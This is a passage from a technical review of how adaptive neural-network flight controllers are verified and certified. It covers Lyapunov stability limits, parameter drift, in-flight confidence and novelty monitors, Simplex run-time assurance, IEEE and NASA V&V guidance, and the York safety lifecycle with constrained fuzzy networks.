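The proof shows that the motion has a peak, but not how high it is. With the starting values above, the peak is √(1 + a²/2), which is 1.22 if a is 1 but 3.67 if a is 5. The designer does not know a, and an aircraft might survive the smaller peak but break up at the larger one. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues (2005), in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, find the same limitation in real controllers. Lyapunov theory shows that the errors are bounded, but engineers cannot use it to calculate the size of the bounds or the time needed to reach them.

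Learning speed matters because there may be only a few seconds to learn after an aircraft is damaged. In the example, a larger γ speeds up learning and lowers the peak, but in practice this has a limit. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that fast learning becomes unstable when the sensors are noisy or the aircraft behaves in ways that the equations omit.

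Jacklin also objects that the proof needs equations for the aircraft, so if damage changes them, nothing can be said about stability. That is too strong for the one-weight controller, because the same argument still applies after a sudden change in a, starting from a new value of V. But the objection holds if damage changes the form of the equations. For example, if damage reversed the effect of the control, so that u pushed x the wrong way, x' would equal (a + k)x, and the controller's learning would make the motion grow faster.

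The proof extends to many weights if the network's output is a weighted sum of fixed inputs, as it was in the second-generation F-15 controller. Each weight adds its own squared term to V. Hidden-layer weights do not fit this pattern because their effect passes through an activation function. *Stochastic Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* (Joshi and Chowdhary, 2021) therefore adapts the output layer in real time with a Lyapunov-based rule and updates the inner layers separately with ordinary supervised training.

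### Noise and the gain that never stops rising

In the learning rule k' = γx², the right-hand side is never negative, so k never falls. This does no harm if the sensor is perfect, because x decays to zero and k stops rising. If the sensor adds random noise n with a root-mean-square size of 0.05, the rule squares the noise along with the signal. Even when the aircraft is exactly on target, k rises on average by 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 a second, or 18 an hour. Engineers call this parameter drift. The noise also adds the term (k − a − c)n² to V', which is positive once k exceeds a + c, so V can rise.

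A higher gain only makes the aircraft steadier in the idealised equations, which leave out the delays in real controllers. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, about that of the F-15's data links, the example oscillates with growing amplitude once the gain k exceeds about 31. Drift raises the gain from 2.73 to this level in roughly an hour and a half, even though nothing is wrong with the aircraft.

Jacklin describes a related problem in controllers that estimate the aircraft's properties. Once the controller is working well, its commands hardly change, and the algorithm starts to treat sensor noise as the effect of tiny control movements. Its estimates then diverge. Engineers can add small deliberate movements, called persistent excitation, to keep the data informative, but these make control worse. They can also switch learning off when the error is small, as the F-15's dead zones did.

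A dead zone in the example would hold k constant whenever the measured x is below, say, 0.2, four times the typical noise. The controller would then not adapt to real motions smaller than that, as happened with the roll errors on the F-15. Another remedy subtracts a small multiple of k from the learning rule, so that the gain decays when it is not in use. With a multiplier of 0.02, however, the gain decays until it only just balances a, and x settles at 0.1 instead of zero.

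Engineers can also cap the gain. If they limit k to 10, the proof still holds for any aircraft with a below 10, because c can be small enough to keep a + c under the cap. If damage raised a to 12, the gain would stay at 10 while the motion grew. The cap brings back an assumption about how severe the damage can be, which adaptation was meant to avoid.

These remedies are easy to try in simulation, but Jacklin thinks they are hard to verify by analysis. The usual measures of safety margin also help little, because they describe controllers with constant gains. He suspects that Lyapunov analysis may never provide the assurance that certification needs, partly because few engineers outside the field can follow the proofs. If nobody can show that a controller is reliable in all conditions, he thinks the applicant can either limit what the controller is required to do, so that the requirements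 are specific enough to test, or install tools that assess it continuously in flight.

### A confidence interval around the output

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed one such tool, the Confidence Tool, which estimates how far a network's output may be from the right value. Its inputs are the network's weights and the history of the data that trained them. It uses Bayesian methods to calculate from the data how probable different values of each weight are, then converts this into a spread of probable outputs.

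Suppose, for example, that a single weight is estimated from the data as 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that its input is 2. The output is then 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correct output lies between about 0.40 and 0.80 with a probability of 95%. A more precise estimate of the weight makes this interval narrower.

Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, ran the tool in three simulations of the F-15. The pilot gave a command 1.5 seconds into each run. With a healthy aircraft, the network made small corrections, and the interval widened a little, then narrowed. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed at that moment, at a different angle each time. The corrections were much larger and the intervals much wider. The worse failure brought the aircraft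 close to its limit of stability, and the output oscillated widely inside a very wide interval.

On the F-15, this information was to go to the pilot, according to Gupta, Guenther and colleagues in *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*. An autonomous aircraft would pass it to its planning software. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a canard failure at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The interval widened sharply at the failure, then narrowed over the pilot's next few commands as the network adapted. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, likewise shows high confidence alongside small control errors after a stabilator failure of 2 degrees.

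These results show that the interval responds to failures and to learning. They do not test an alarm, because neither Gupta and Schumann nor Gupta, Guenther and colleagues set a width that should trigger a response, and without a threshold nobody can count false or late alarms. Jacklin and colleagues propose using the tool's output to stop and start learning, but the threshold would be difficult to choose. The interval is widest just after a failure, so a rule that stopped learning whenever confidence was low could stop it just when the aircraft needed it.

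A narrow interval can also be misleading, because the tool cannot distinguish the best set of weights from a local optimum, as Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge. The tool does not measure how the aircraft flies either. In a separate analysis, Gupta and colleagues fitted a simple model to the simulated pitch response. The damping was 1.1 and the effective delay 0.005 seconds for the healthy aircraft, compared with 0.63 and 0.026 seconds for the damaged aircraft with a fully trained network. The damaged aircraft would still have handled noticeably differently for the pilot.

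### Unfamiliar data and unsettled learning

A group at West Virginia University monitored the data going into the F-15's first-generation learning network and the changes inside it. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, 2004) describes both monitors.

The first is a novelty detector. It receives 20 frames of data a second, each a point with seven coordinates that include the Mach number, the angle of attack, the altitude and three errors in the aircraft's stability and control derivatives. Engineers first record normal flight and find the smallest sphere that encloses the recorded points. If the sphere has centre m and radius R, a new point z counts as familiar when

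|z − m|² ≤ R²

Real flight data rarely fill a sphere, so support vector data description first transforms the points with a function of the distance between them. The boundary can then follow the shape of the data in the original coordinates. The method's main advantage is that it needs no examples of failures, since an aircraft may suffer damage nobody has simulated.

The group drew the boundary from 800 data points, which covered 40 seconds of normal simulated flight. They then simulated two ten-second runs with a failure halfway through each. The left stabilator jammed at 3 degrees in one run, and the right aileron lost half its surface in the other. The novelty score rose at the failure in both runs and rose further for the aileron.

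The detector raises an alarm when a point lies more than a set distance outside the boundary, and engineers must choose that distance by testing in each application. A large distance makes the detector miss more failures, while a small one causes false alarms in normal flight. At 20 frames a second, a detector that wrongly rejected one normal frame in a thousand would give a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Liu and colleagues report that the detector separated faulty from normal behaviour, but they give no false-alarm rate, and 40 seconds of flight can cover only a little of an aircraft's normal behaviour.

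The second monitor tracks the network's learning with four "Lyapunov-like" functions, which the group built from things they could measure. The monitor cannot calculate the V of a stability proof, because V contains unknown properties of the aircraft, such as a in the one-weight example. The network represents its data by a set of connected nodes, and the functions compare distances between the nodes with distances in the incoming data. High values mean that the network does not yet represent the data well, and values near zero mean that it does.

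All four functions had no large spikes before the failures and jumped when the failures occurred. After the stabilator jammed, they approached zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds. They took longer after the loss of part of the aileron. An engineer can therefore see directly how long adaptation takes, which a Lyapunov proof does not show. But the functions fall to zero whenever the network reproduces its data, even if the data came from a faulty sensor. An engineer still has to judge whether the resulting control is adequate.

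The two monitors also conflict. The novelty detector is supposed to keep abnormal data out of the network, but the network has to learn from the abnormal data that a real failure produces. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) use the duration and size of the novelty to distinguish brief disturbances, such as gusts, from failures, such as a jammed control surface. Waiting to see whether the novelty lasts reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real failure, and the aircraft may be diverging in the meantime.

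Their stability monitor suits a network that learns from every new frame. They find it ineffective when the system buffers data and trains in batches, and instead use a "validity index", a measure of trust in each output. In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (2005), Liu found that this index identified regions where data were sparse or learning was inadequate. Of the West Virginia work, Yerramalla's *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (2005) deals most directly with alarm errors. It plots the stability monitor's sensitivity against its selectivity, so that an engineer can see how many false alarms to expect at a given detection rate. It also predicts, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network will need to settle again.

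### Handing over to an assured controller

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it safely. *Proposed Real Time Performance Evaluation of Two Types of Adaptive Neural Network* (2004) suggests switching to a conventional controller, where one is available, based on the measured performance of the adaptive one. The Simplex architecture, devised by the computer scientist Lui Sha, bases the switch on the states from which the conventional controller can still recover the system.

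The Simplex architecture has an untrusted controller, an assured controller and a monitor. The untrusted controller normally flies the aircraft. Engineers often use a Lyapunov function to work out the set of states from which the assured controller can certainly recover the aircraft. The monitor calculates that function during flight, and the assured controller takes over when the state reaches a boundary inside the safe set. Rushby compares this boundary to a guardrail in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*.

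The earlier example shows where the guardrail has to go. With a = 1 as before, x' = x + u, but suppose the control surface can correct by at most 1 in either direction. Full opposite control brings x back if it is below 1, but above 1 the motion grows even at full control, and no controller can recover. The guardrail must also allow for delay. Suppose the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to switch, and the untrusted controller applies full control in the wrong direction during that time. Then x rises from its value b at the guardrail to (b + 1)e^0.1 − 1, which stays below 1 only if b is below about 0.81.

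With the guardrail at 0.8, the safety argument covers the assured controller, the monitor and the switch, all of which engineers can specify and verify by ordinary methods. Nobody needs to know what the network has learned or why it gave a command. The monitors on the F-15 followed a similar principle.

If damage halves the power of the control surface, recovery is possible only while x is below 0.5. At the old guardrail of 0.8, the assured controller takes over as designed and applies full control, but the motion keeps growing. A guardrail at 0.4 would have coped with this damage, though not with much worse, and would cause more takeovers in normal flight.

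### The switchover problem

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argues that this difficulty undermines the main reason for wanting adaptive control. Every controller depends on an assumption about the damage it has to handle. Certification is a standard problem if the damage fits that assumption, but simulation gives only weak assurance for anything else. He considers a useful assumption almost impossible to state. If part of a wing surface is missing, for example, the assumption would have to specify whether it came off cleanly or is still flapping. For the failure of a single actuator, he thinks more fault tolerance would be a better investment. He concludes that engineers may as well certify the controller for an undamaged aircraft.

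That leaves two designs. In one, a classical controller flies the healthy aircraft and an adaptive one takes over after damage. Rushby considers an automatic switch between them impossible to certify, and he thinks pilots would never use a manual one. In the other design, the adaptive controller flies all the time, so it has to be certified as the aircraft's normal controller. Simplex helps while the aircraft is healthy, because the guardrail restrains the adaptive controller. After damage, however, the guardrail may force a return to a controller that cannot fly the aircraft. The system would therefore have to decide when to remove the guardrail, which is the same problem as deciding when to switch controllers in the first design.

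Rushby's "impossible" is his own opinion, and he offers no proof, but the halved control surface shows why the claim is plausible. An automatic switch would have to tell damage from turbulence, a faulty sensor or a fault in the learning software, within seconds and with very few mistakes. The monitors described above have not been shown to do this.

He does propose a way to verify the adaptive controller itself. The first step is to assume that the adaptation is small and show that the classical part then keeps the aircraft stable. The second is to assume that the classical part behaves well and show that the adaptation then stays small. Although each step assumes what the other shows, the argument can be sound if each condition at one moment guarantees the other at the next, so that neither can be the first to fail. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010)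 used software to find assumptions and guarantees of this sort for an adaptive flight controller. A monitor could also enforce small adaptation in normal flight and lift the restriction as a last resort, but a person or system would again have to decide when to lift it.

Jacklin (2008) suggests a possible answer to the part of the objection about pilots. If the pilot switches the adaptive controller on, regulators might certify it as an aid, at a lower safety category. He points to an autopilot on Cirrus light aircraft with a button that levels the wings, even from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. This shows that manufacturers can get a manual recovery function certified. It answers only part of the objection, because the button works on an intact aircraft and a pilot can usually tell that the wings are not level. A pilot with a damaged aircraft would have to judge whether an unfamiliar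 controller would fly it better than the current one. The wider question was still open in 2018, when Nguyen, at NASA Ames, listed certification gaps among his topics in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*.

Rushby is more optimistic about a more modest use of adaptive control. A conventional aircraft may need as many as 30 sets of scheduled gains, and engineers have to certify each set and the transitions between them. In a Simplex design, a few crude controllers could guarantee safety, while an adaptive controller working inside their limits could provide good handling and efficient trim. The fallback would be designed for a healthy aircraft, which is normally what it would have to control. Advocates justify more ambitious uses by citing accidents such as the crash of a DC-10 at Sioux City after it lost its hydraulics and that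 of a 737 near Pittsburgh after its rudder moved to an extreme position. Rushby disagrees, arguing that the preferred solution in both cases is a better aeroplane.

### From Simplex to a standard

Aviation has since standardised the general idea under the name run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM International first issued the standard for drones, as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). It sets out good practice for designing and testing the arrangement. An applicant who follows it can offer an aviation authority evidence that the arrangement keeps a drone with complex functions acceptably safe.

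ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that are complex or unassured. Such a function may be a commercial product that ASTM describes as not developed to traditional aerospace standards. A neural network could also qualify. The current edition, F3269-21, is no longer limited to unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include specialists from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explain the reasoning behind the revision.

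Adding a monitor and fallback controller reduces the testing the network needs. Suppose the monitor and fallback together fail at most once in 10,000 demands, a rate that a test rig can demonstrate. If the network gives a dangerous command less than once in 100,000 hours, the whole system fails less than once in a billion hours. Demonstrating the network's rate with 99% confidence takes about 460,000 failure-free hours, or 19 days on a thousand test rigs. Testing the network alone to the full requirement would take 525 years on the same rigs.

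The calculation assumes that the network's failure rate is constant, which online learning does not guarantee, and that the fallback is as reliable when the network fails as at other times. The second assumption is reasonable when the network fails on an undamaged aircraft, but damage can make the network and the fallback fail together. Damage also changes the effect of false alarms. On an undamaged aircraft, an unnecessary takeover reduces performance somewhat, so engineers can set the monitor to intervene early. On a damaged aircraft that only the adaptive controller can fly, the same setting could cause a crash.

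## Guidance that fits neural networks into the IEEE verification lifecycle

Monitors and fallback controllers limit the harm a learning network can do, but a project team still has to decide which checks to make and when. For conventional software, IEEE Std 1012 lists verification and validation tasks for each stage of a product's life. Neural networks had no equivalent in the early 2000s, so NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility contracted the Institute for Scientific Research, which had worked on the F-15's learning software, to develop a guide, as Taylor (2005) explains in *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*.

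In independent verification and validation (IV&V), the reviewers work for neither the developer nor the buyer. NASA applies IV&V to projects that are human-rated, cost several hundred million dollars or more, or have high priority and complexity, according to its *Adaptive IV&V for Complex Software Systems* (2022). Its reviewers therefore need methods that work on networks they did not build. The usual method is to test the network on data similar to its training data. Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, consider this adequate for most applications but not for safety-critical ones. They add that ordinary assurance methods do not account for systems that change after deployment.

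The resulting book, *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* by Pullum, Taylor and Darrah (2007), is a supplement to the 1998 edition of IEEE Std 1012. It groups its advice under six processes: management, acquisition, supply, development, operation and maintenance. NASA's Dryden and Ames centres had already produced their own process guide, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* by Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002). The guide follows a related standard for software lifecycles, IEEE/EIA 12207.0.

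### Extra tasks at each stage

Mackall and colleagues keep the ordinary tasks and add others for neural networks. The table gives the main additions.

| Stage | Ordinary task | Added for a frozen network | Added for a network that learns in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and planning | Check the supplier's ability and the staff's training | Include neural-network experts and testers with safety-critical experience | The same |
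| Requirements | Check that they are feasible, consistent and testable | Specify the learning algorithm, training data, acceptable error and stopping rule | Check the stability proof; limit the time or number of cycles for learning |
| Design | Trace the design to the requirements | Check the number of weights, the coverage of the data and the smoothness of the output | Check the whole boundary of each learned region |
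| Code | Trace the code to the design | Test the network's code separately from its training | Test each module in the same way |
| Integration | Check that the parts work together | Check that inputs and outputs have the right scale | Check that live estimates and stored values arrive in matching form |
| Testing | Check that the software suits its intended use | Test failed inputs, stability margins and points between the training data | Measure the time to adapt; compare versions of the network |

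The last column is the weakest because Mackall and colleagues concentrated on frozen networks and left most of online learning to research then under way. Their test for a stability proof, which requires a Lyapunov function that decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium point, also rejects some sound controllers. The one-weight controller in the previous section fails this test because its V stays constant whenever the unwanted motion is zero, whatever the gain, even though the motion always converges.

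The 2007 book also covers operation and maintenance. When engineers maintain conventional software, they assess each proposed change and repeat the earlier tasks it affects. Online learning changes the system without anyone proposing a change, so some checking has to happen during operation. Pullum and colleagues devote a section to operational monitors. In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, Pullum later repeated that online learning requires monitoring and added that engineers must ensure the system's exploration does not lead to unsafe states.

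### What the network may learn

Mackall and colleagues include a sample specification for the frozen network in the F-15's first generation. One requirement is that the outputs be accurate enough to keep the aircraft stable throughout its flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which it flies. To test the network against this requirement, someone must first work out how much error the aircraft can tolerate.

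Another requirement does give figures, limiting the largest error to below about 15 percent of a variable's range and the root-mean-square error, a kind of average, to below about 5 percent. Both limits are necessary. A network that is wrong by 30 percent of the range at ten test points in a thousand and exactly right at the rest would meet the second limit, with a root-mean-square error of 3 percent, but fail the first.

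The specification also limits the inputs to the range of the training data, which covered altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6. If an input falls outside its range, the software replaces it with the nearest permitted value. The canards could move to +15 degrees, but the training data stopped at +5 because the aircraft's normal control schedule went no further. If a failure left a canard at +10 degrees, the network would receive the value +5 and supply derivatives for the wrong position. The controller therefore also needs a warning when the aircraft leaves the training range.

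A network that learns in service also needs limits on its learning. Darrah, Taylor and Skias note in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* that a failure may cause learning outside the expected input ranges. They also suggest investigating whether the network retains its earlier learning after a failure. Forgetting may help if the damage is permanent, but if a faulty sensor caused the change, the network will need its old knowledge again. The requirements therefore have to state what the network must keep as well as what it may learn.

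### Training data and the size of the network

The designer has to choose a network with enough weights to represent the relation, but not so many that it fits the training examples and fails on new ones. Mackall and colleagues suggest starting small and adding weights, or starting large and removing them. They link the size of the network to the amount of data by a rule of thumb:

N ≈ W/e

N is the number of training examples, W is the number of weights, and e is the permitted error. For an error of 1 percent, the developer needs 100 examples per weight. The smallest of the F-15's 34 training sets had about 500 records, enough for only five weights at 1 percent error, or 25 at 5 percent.

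The rule counts examples regardless of how much information they add. In the sample training data, one coefficient is 0.00093 at a sideslip angle of 5 degrees, −0.001758 at 7.5 degrees and −0.004445 at 10 degrees. The middle value is halfway between the other two, to the precision given, so it looks interpolated rather than separately measured. Interpolated rows increase N without adding information about the aircraft.

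The sample test data has the same weakness. Mackall and colleagues ask for test data that is independent of the training data, but their test value at 6.25 degrees is −0.000415, almost exactly halfway between the training values at 5 and 7.5 degrees. All but one of the other test values listed for the same speed and angle of attack are also almost exactly halfway between neighbouring training values. The exception, at 20 degrees, nearly repeats the training value for that angle. Passing this test shows that a network interpolates linearly between the entries of a table. It does not show how the aircraft behaves between those entries, or whether the table describes the right aircraft. The test could not have revealed, for example, that the F-15's table assumed the wrong engine nozzles.

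Reviewers therefore need the provenance of the data, a record of where each value came from and what the developers did to it. The F-15 specification shows that a project can lose this record. Some of the networks had large errors or grew too big, so the developers trained them on a smaller flight envelope. By 2002, no data existed to show which networks these were, so a reviewer could not tell from the specification the limits of the flight envelope on which each network was trained.

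### When training stops and which weights fly

Mackall and colleagues list three criteria for stopping training: the error falls below a set value, training reaches a set number of cycles, or further cycles bring almost no improvement. The third can stop training while the network is still wrong. The S-shaped activation function is nearly flat for large inputs, so the calculated weight changes may become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Badly scaled inputs, such as one that runs from 0 to 0.5 and another that runs from 0 to 100,000, can also make the computed error so small that it appears to be zero.

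Developers can also test the network on separate data during training and stop when the results no longer improve. *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks*, part of the York research that led to a separate safety lifecycle, notes that this method relies heavily on test sets. If the test set consists of interpolated values, developers will stop when the network best matches the interpolation. A network that learns in service has no final training cycle, so it needs rules for pausing and resuming learning, such as the F-15's dead zones.

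Once training ends, configuration control has to ensure that the aircraft carries the weights the engineers tested. The F-15's frozen network existed in Ada, C, Matlab and Simulink versions. Mackall and colleagues ask engineers to check that loading does not alter the weights and that each new implementation matches the previous one. The final weights are enough to reproduce the network's outputs, but to repeat the training, developers also need the data, its order, the initial weights and the learning algorithm's settings.

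Online learning makes this record harder to keep. The weights at landing differ from those at take-off, and the project team must decide which set to load for the next flight. If the team keeps the learned weights, two aircraft with the same part number will soon carry different networks. If it restores the originals, every flight starts from a tested state, but the network loses what it learned about lasting damage. In either case, investigators can reconstruct a past output only if the system recorded the weights or all the inputs that changed them.

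### Extracting rules from a network

Reviewers could check a network more easily if they could read what it had learned. Darrah and colleagues tried to convert the F-15's first-generation learning network into rules of the form "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the output is this". This network, called a dynamic cell structure, represents its data with nodes and matches each input to the nearest node. Each node therefore has a region of inputs closer to it than to any other node.

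During learning, the nearest node moves a fraction ε of the way towards the input:

new position = old position + ε × (input − old position)

Neighbouring nodes move too. The network strengthens the connection between the two nodes nearest the input and lets other connections weaken until it removes them.

The extraction algorithm first records which node is nearest to each training example and groups the examples by node. For each group, it finds the smallest and largest value of every input. These ranges, joined by "and", form the "if" part of the rule. The "then" part is a category or, for a continuous output, another range.

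Darrah and colleagues first tested the algorithm on the Iris data, a standard set of measurements from 150 flowers of three species. They divided the flowers into five groups of 30, trained the network on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been used for testing. The rules and the network agreed on 82 percent of the classifications. This figure does not show how often either one named the right species.

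Darrah and colleagues then used data from an F-15 simulator, with seven inputs and 26 outputs spread over five networks. One rule covers speeds from Mach 0.73926 to 0.7738, and the next starts at Mach 0.77404. At Mach 0.7739 neither rule applies, but the network would still find a nearest node and produce an output. The researchers give no accuracy figure for the flight rules and were still working out how to measure their accuracy.

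The rules can misdescribe the network's behaviour even when they fit all the training data, because each rule describes a rectangular box and the regions around the nodes usually have slanting edges. Suppose one node is at (0, 0) and another at (1, 1), and the training examples nearest to the first are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). The rule for the first node then covers every point with both coordinates between 0 and 0.9. This rule fits both training examples, but it also covers (0.8, 0.8), which is much closer to the second node, so the network would treat that point differently.

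A later geometric method produced rules that agreed 100 percent with one trained instance of the network, so they also reproduce its mistakes. If the network learns in service, the rules describe it only as it was when they were produced, since the next learning step may move a node and change the boundaries. Darrah and colleagues suggest applying formal methods, such as a model checker, to the rules. A proof about the rules holds for the network only if they match it at every possible input and its weights have not changed since the rules were produced.

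Even approximate rules can help a reviewer find errors. Darrah and colleagues compared the ranges in the rules with those in the project's requirements. If some nodes start with all their values at zero, for example, the rules may include a speed of zero, which lies outside the flight envelope. Engineers can also compare neighbouring rules to check that the outputs change smoothly. More exact rules would make this harder, because an exact description of the regions may be no easier to understand than the weights.

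### Later standards

IEEE has revised Std 1012 since 1998, and its 2016 edition covers systems and hardware as well as software, so anyone who uses the 2007 book now has to match its advice to a newer set of tasks. Pullum considers many techniques from that period still relevant but says that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, has added unsolved problems. For example, developers have no strong guarantee that a data set is large enough, and no agreed best way to measure how much of a network's behaviour their tests cover.

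The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a broader technical specification, ISO/IEC 42119-3. The final draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation as complements to testing, from the planning of an AI system to its monitoring in service. Voting closed in September 2025, and the draft went back to its committee in October. The specification was still unpublished in April 2026, so developers could use the draft as advice but could not claim compliance with a finished specification.

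The draft addresses systems that change during deployment through software updates, improved algorithms or new data. ISO/IEC warns that such changes can affect the conditions under which organisations carry out or repeat their analysis, and asks them to plan the analysis with this in mind. The specification is meant for all kinds of AI system and does not prescribe a single approach, so a team with a learning flight controller would still have to set its own limits on the weights and decide which checks to repeat after the weights change.

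## The York safety lifecycle for neural networks

A project team could complete every task in NASA's process guide and still not know what its network would do in a dangerous situation. Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, thought this uncertainty was why safety engineers usually allowed networks only to advise people. In *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks* (2003), they set out the claims a safety case for a network would need. They then designed a lifecycle and a restricted kind of network to support those claims.

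### Test scores and process records

If a neural network in an engine controller gives ten wrong answers in 10,000 tests, its error rate is 0.1 percent. But if those ten were the only tests at one engine speed, the controller may fail whenever the engine runs at that speed. Engineers can sort the errors by speed once they suspect a problem, but sorting can't reveal failures under conditions that the test set omits.

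Developers at the time tried to improve matters by combining several differently trained networks or by attaching error bars to the outputs. Kurd and Kelly object that each network remains a black box, so engineers cannot carry out a hazard analysis, which requires working out how each part of a system might contribute to harm. For highly critical uses they want analytical arguments as well as testing, as the British Defence Standard 00-55 required for conventional software.

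Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, are also sceptical of process evidence, the records showing that a team followed prescribed steps. They criticise a 1996 proposal, co-written by Austin, for certifying networks, because many of its requirements concerned team management and coding, and it did not explain how these requirements made the network's behaviour safer.

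*Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007), a York report prepared for NASA, points out that the program that runs a network is ordinary software, which a developer could build to the highest level of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. This would verify that the program applies the weights properly, but it would not validate the behaviour that the weights produce.

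### Four claims about the network

Kurd and Kelly set out their safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The top claim is that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function in a stated context, and four criteria support it. The table combines the 2003 criteria with the faults that Kurd, Kelly and Austin later listed for each.

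| Criterion | Failures it guards against | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Function: the network maps inputs to outputs safely | A wrong weight, connection or structure gives a hazardous output for a valid input, or makes the output jump | Analysis of what each part of the network contributes |
| Repeatability: behaviour stays predictable during learning | Learning turns a safe output into a hazardous one; the network outgrows its memory or responds too late | Limits on learning, derived from hazard analysis |
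| Input faults: the network tolerates them | An input outside the valid range produces a hazardous output or corrupts the weights | Detection and suppression of bad inputs, or proof that they cannot occur |
| Output: the network never produces a hazardous one | An output is missing or outside the safe range, whatever the cause | Output monitors or bounds; black-box arguments may be enough |

In 2003 the function criterion required a "correct" mapping, but by 2007 it required a safe one. An engine controller that wastes fuel, for example, is incorrect but not necessarily dangerous. The network may also cover only part of the desired function, provided that engineers have dealt with every hazard in that part. This is sensible because developers often choose a network when nobody can specify the whole function. But the system then has to recognise when it leaves the covered part, and something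 else has to take over.

### From rules to a network and back

Most networks store their behaviour in weights that nobody can interpret, which makes the function criterion very hard to meet. Kurd and Kelly therefore chose "hybrid" networks, whose structure represents if-then rules. Suppose engineers want such a network to set the inlet guide vanes of a jet engine, which direct incoming air into the compressor. The lifecycle would run as follows:

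1. Experts write down what they know as rules, such as "if the compressor speed is high, make the vane angle small". Nobody expects these rules to be complete or entirely right. In preliminary hazard identification, engineers list the possible dangers in real-world terms.
2. In functional hazard analysis, they work out how each rule could contribute to a hazard. They can add a rule to prevent one, and they can plan extra training data for the critical rules.
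3. An algorithm translates the rules into neurons, connections and weights.
4. Training refines the rules and may add neurons that represent new ones, a stage called dynamic learning. Between rounds, engineers extract the current rules and check them for hazards, in a preliminary system safety assessment. If they find a hazard, they correct the rule by hand or devise new training data, then train again.
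5. Engineers repeat the functional hazard analysis on the refined rules, this time asking how far each rule may safely change. They translate the rules back into a network, together with limits on those changes.
6. In static learning, the network adjusts its rules within the limits but cannot change its structure. This stage can continue in service, and engineers can extract the rules at any time to see what has changed.

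Kurd, Kelly and Austin draw the lifecycle as a W because the project goes from readable rules at the top down to learning at the bottom and back up, twice. The analyses done during the project supply evidence for the final safety case. The second functional hazard analysis matters most for an adaptive system, because it must cover everything the network might learn after certification, before certification is granted.

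An earlier lifecycle for critical networks, published by Rodvold in 1999, relied on a complete specification at the start. The York lifecycle does not, but it still depends on experts who can write useful initial rules and recognise dangerous ones.

### A limit on every rule

The network that Kurd and Kelly designed for this lifecycle is the safety critical artificial neural network, or SCANN. Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, built it by adding safety constraints to an existing type of network that represents fuzzy rules. An ordinary rule either applies or does not, while a fuzzy rule can apply to any degree from 0 to 1. If several rules apply at once, a simple network of this kind averages their conclusions, giving more weight to the rules that apply more strongly:

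output = (m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Here m is the degree to which a rule applies, and c is the rule's conclusion.

Take the rule "if the compressor speed is medium, set the vanes to 20 degrees", with invented numbers. It applies fully at 70 percent of maximum speed, and its degree falls in a straight line to 0 at 60 and 80 percent. The neighbouring rule for high speed gives 10 degrees. It applies fully at 80 percent, and its degree falls to 0 at 70 and 90. At 76 percent, the medium-speed rule applies to a degree of 0.4 and the high-speed rule to a degree of 0.6, so

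angle = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 degrees

Suppose hazard analysis shows that the medium-speed rule can safely give any angle from 17 to 22 degrees and the high-speed rule any angle from 8 to 12, and that the resulting averages are also safe. The software keeps each rule's output within its range. At 76 percent speed, the angle must then be between 0.4 × 17 + 0.6 × 8 = 11.6 degrees and 0.4 × 22 + 0.6 × 12 = 16 degrees.

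Suppose the engine wears and the best angle at this speed becomes 18 degrees, 4 more than the network gives. If each rule's conclusion moves by half the error times the rule's degree, the medium-speed rule goes from 20 to 20.8 degrees and the high-speed rule from 10 to 11.2, which raises the angle to 15.04 degrees. After a few more steps, both rules reach their upper limits and the angle stops at 16 degrees.

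This proof covers every angle that the two rules could learn, so engineers don't need to know the network's history or test each combination of weights. It also shows that between 70 and 80 percent speed, the angle can never change by more than (22 − 8)/10 = 1.4 degrees per percentage point of speed.

These limits hold only while the triangles stay fixed. If learning could also change the triangles, the medium-speed rule might end at 74 percent while the high-speed rule began at 76. At 75 percent neither rule would apply, and the formula would divide zero by zero. The constraints must therefore keep neighbouring rules overlapping. The limits also depend on an accurate speed sensor. If the sensor shows 70 percent when the true speed is 80, the vanes may go to 22 degrees when only 8 to 12 is safe.

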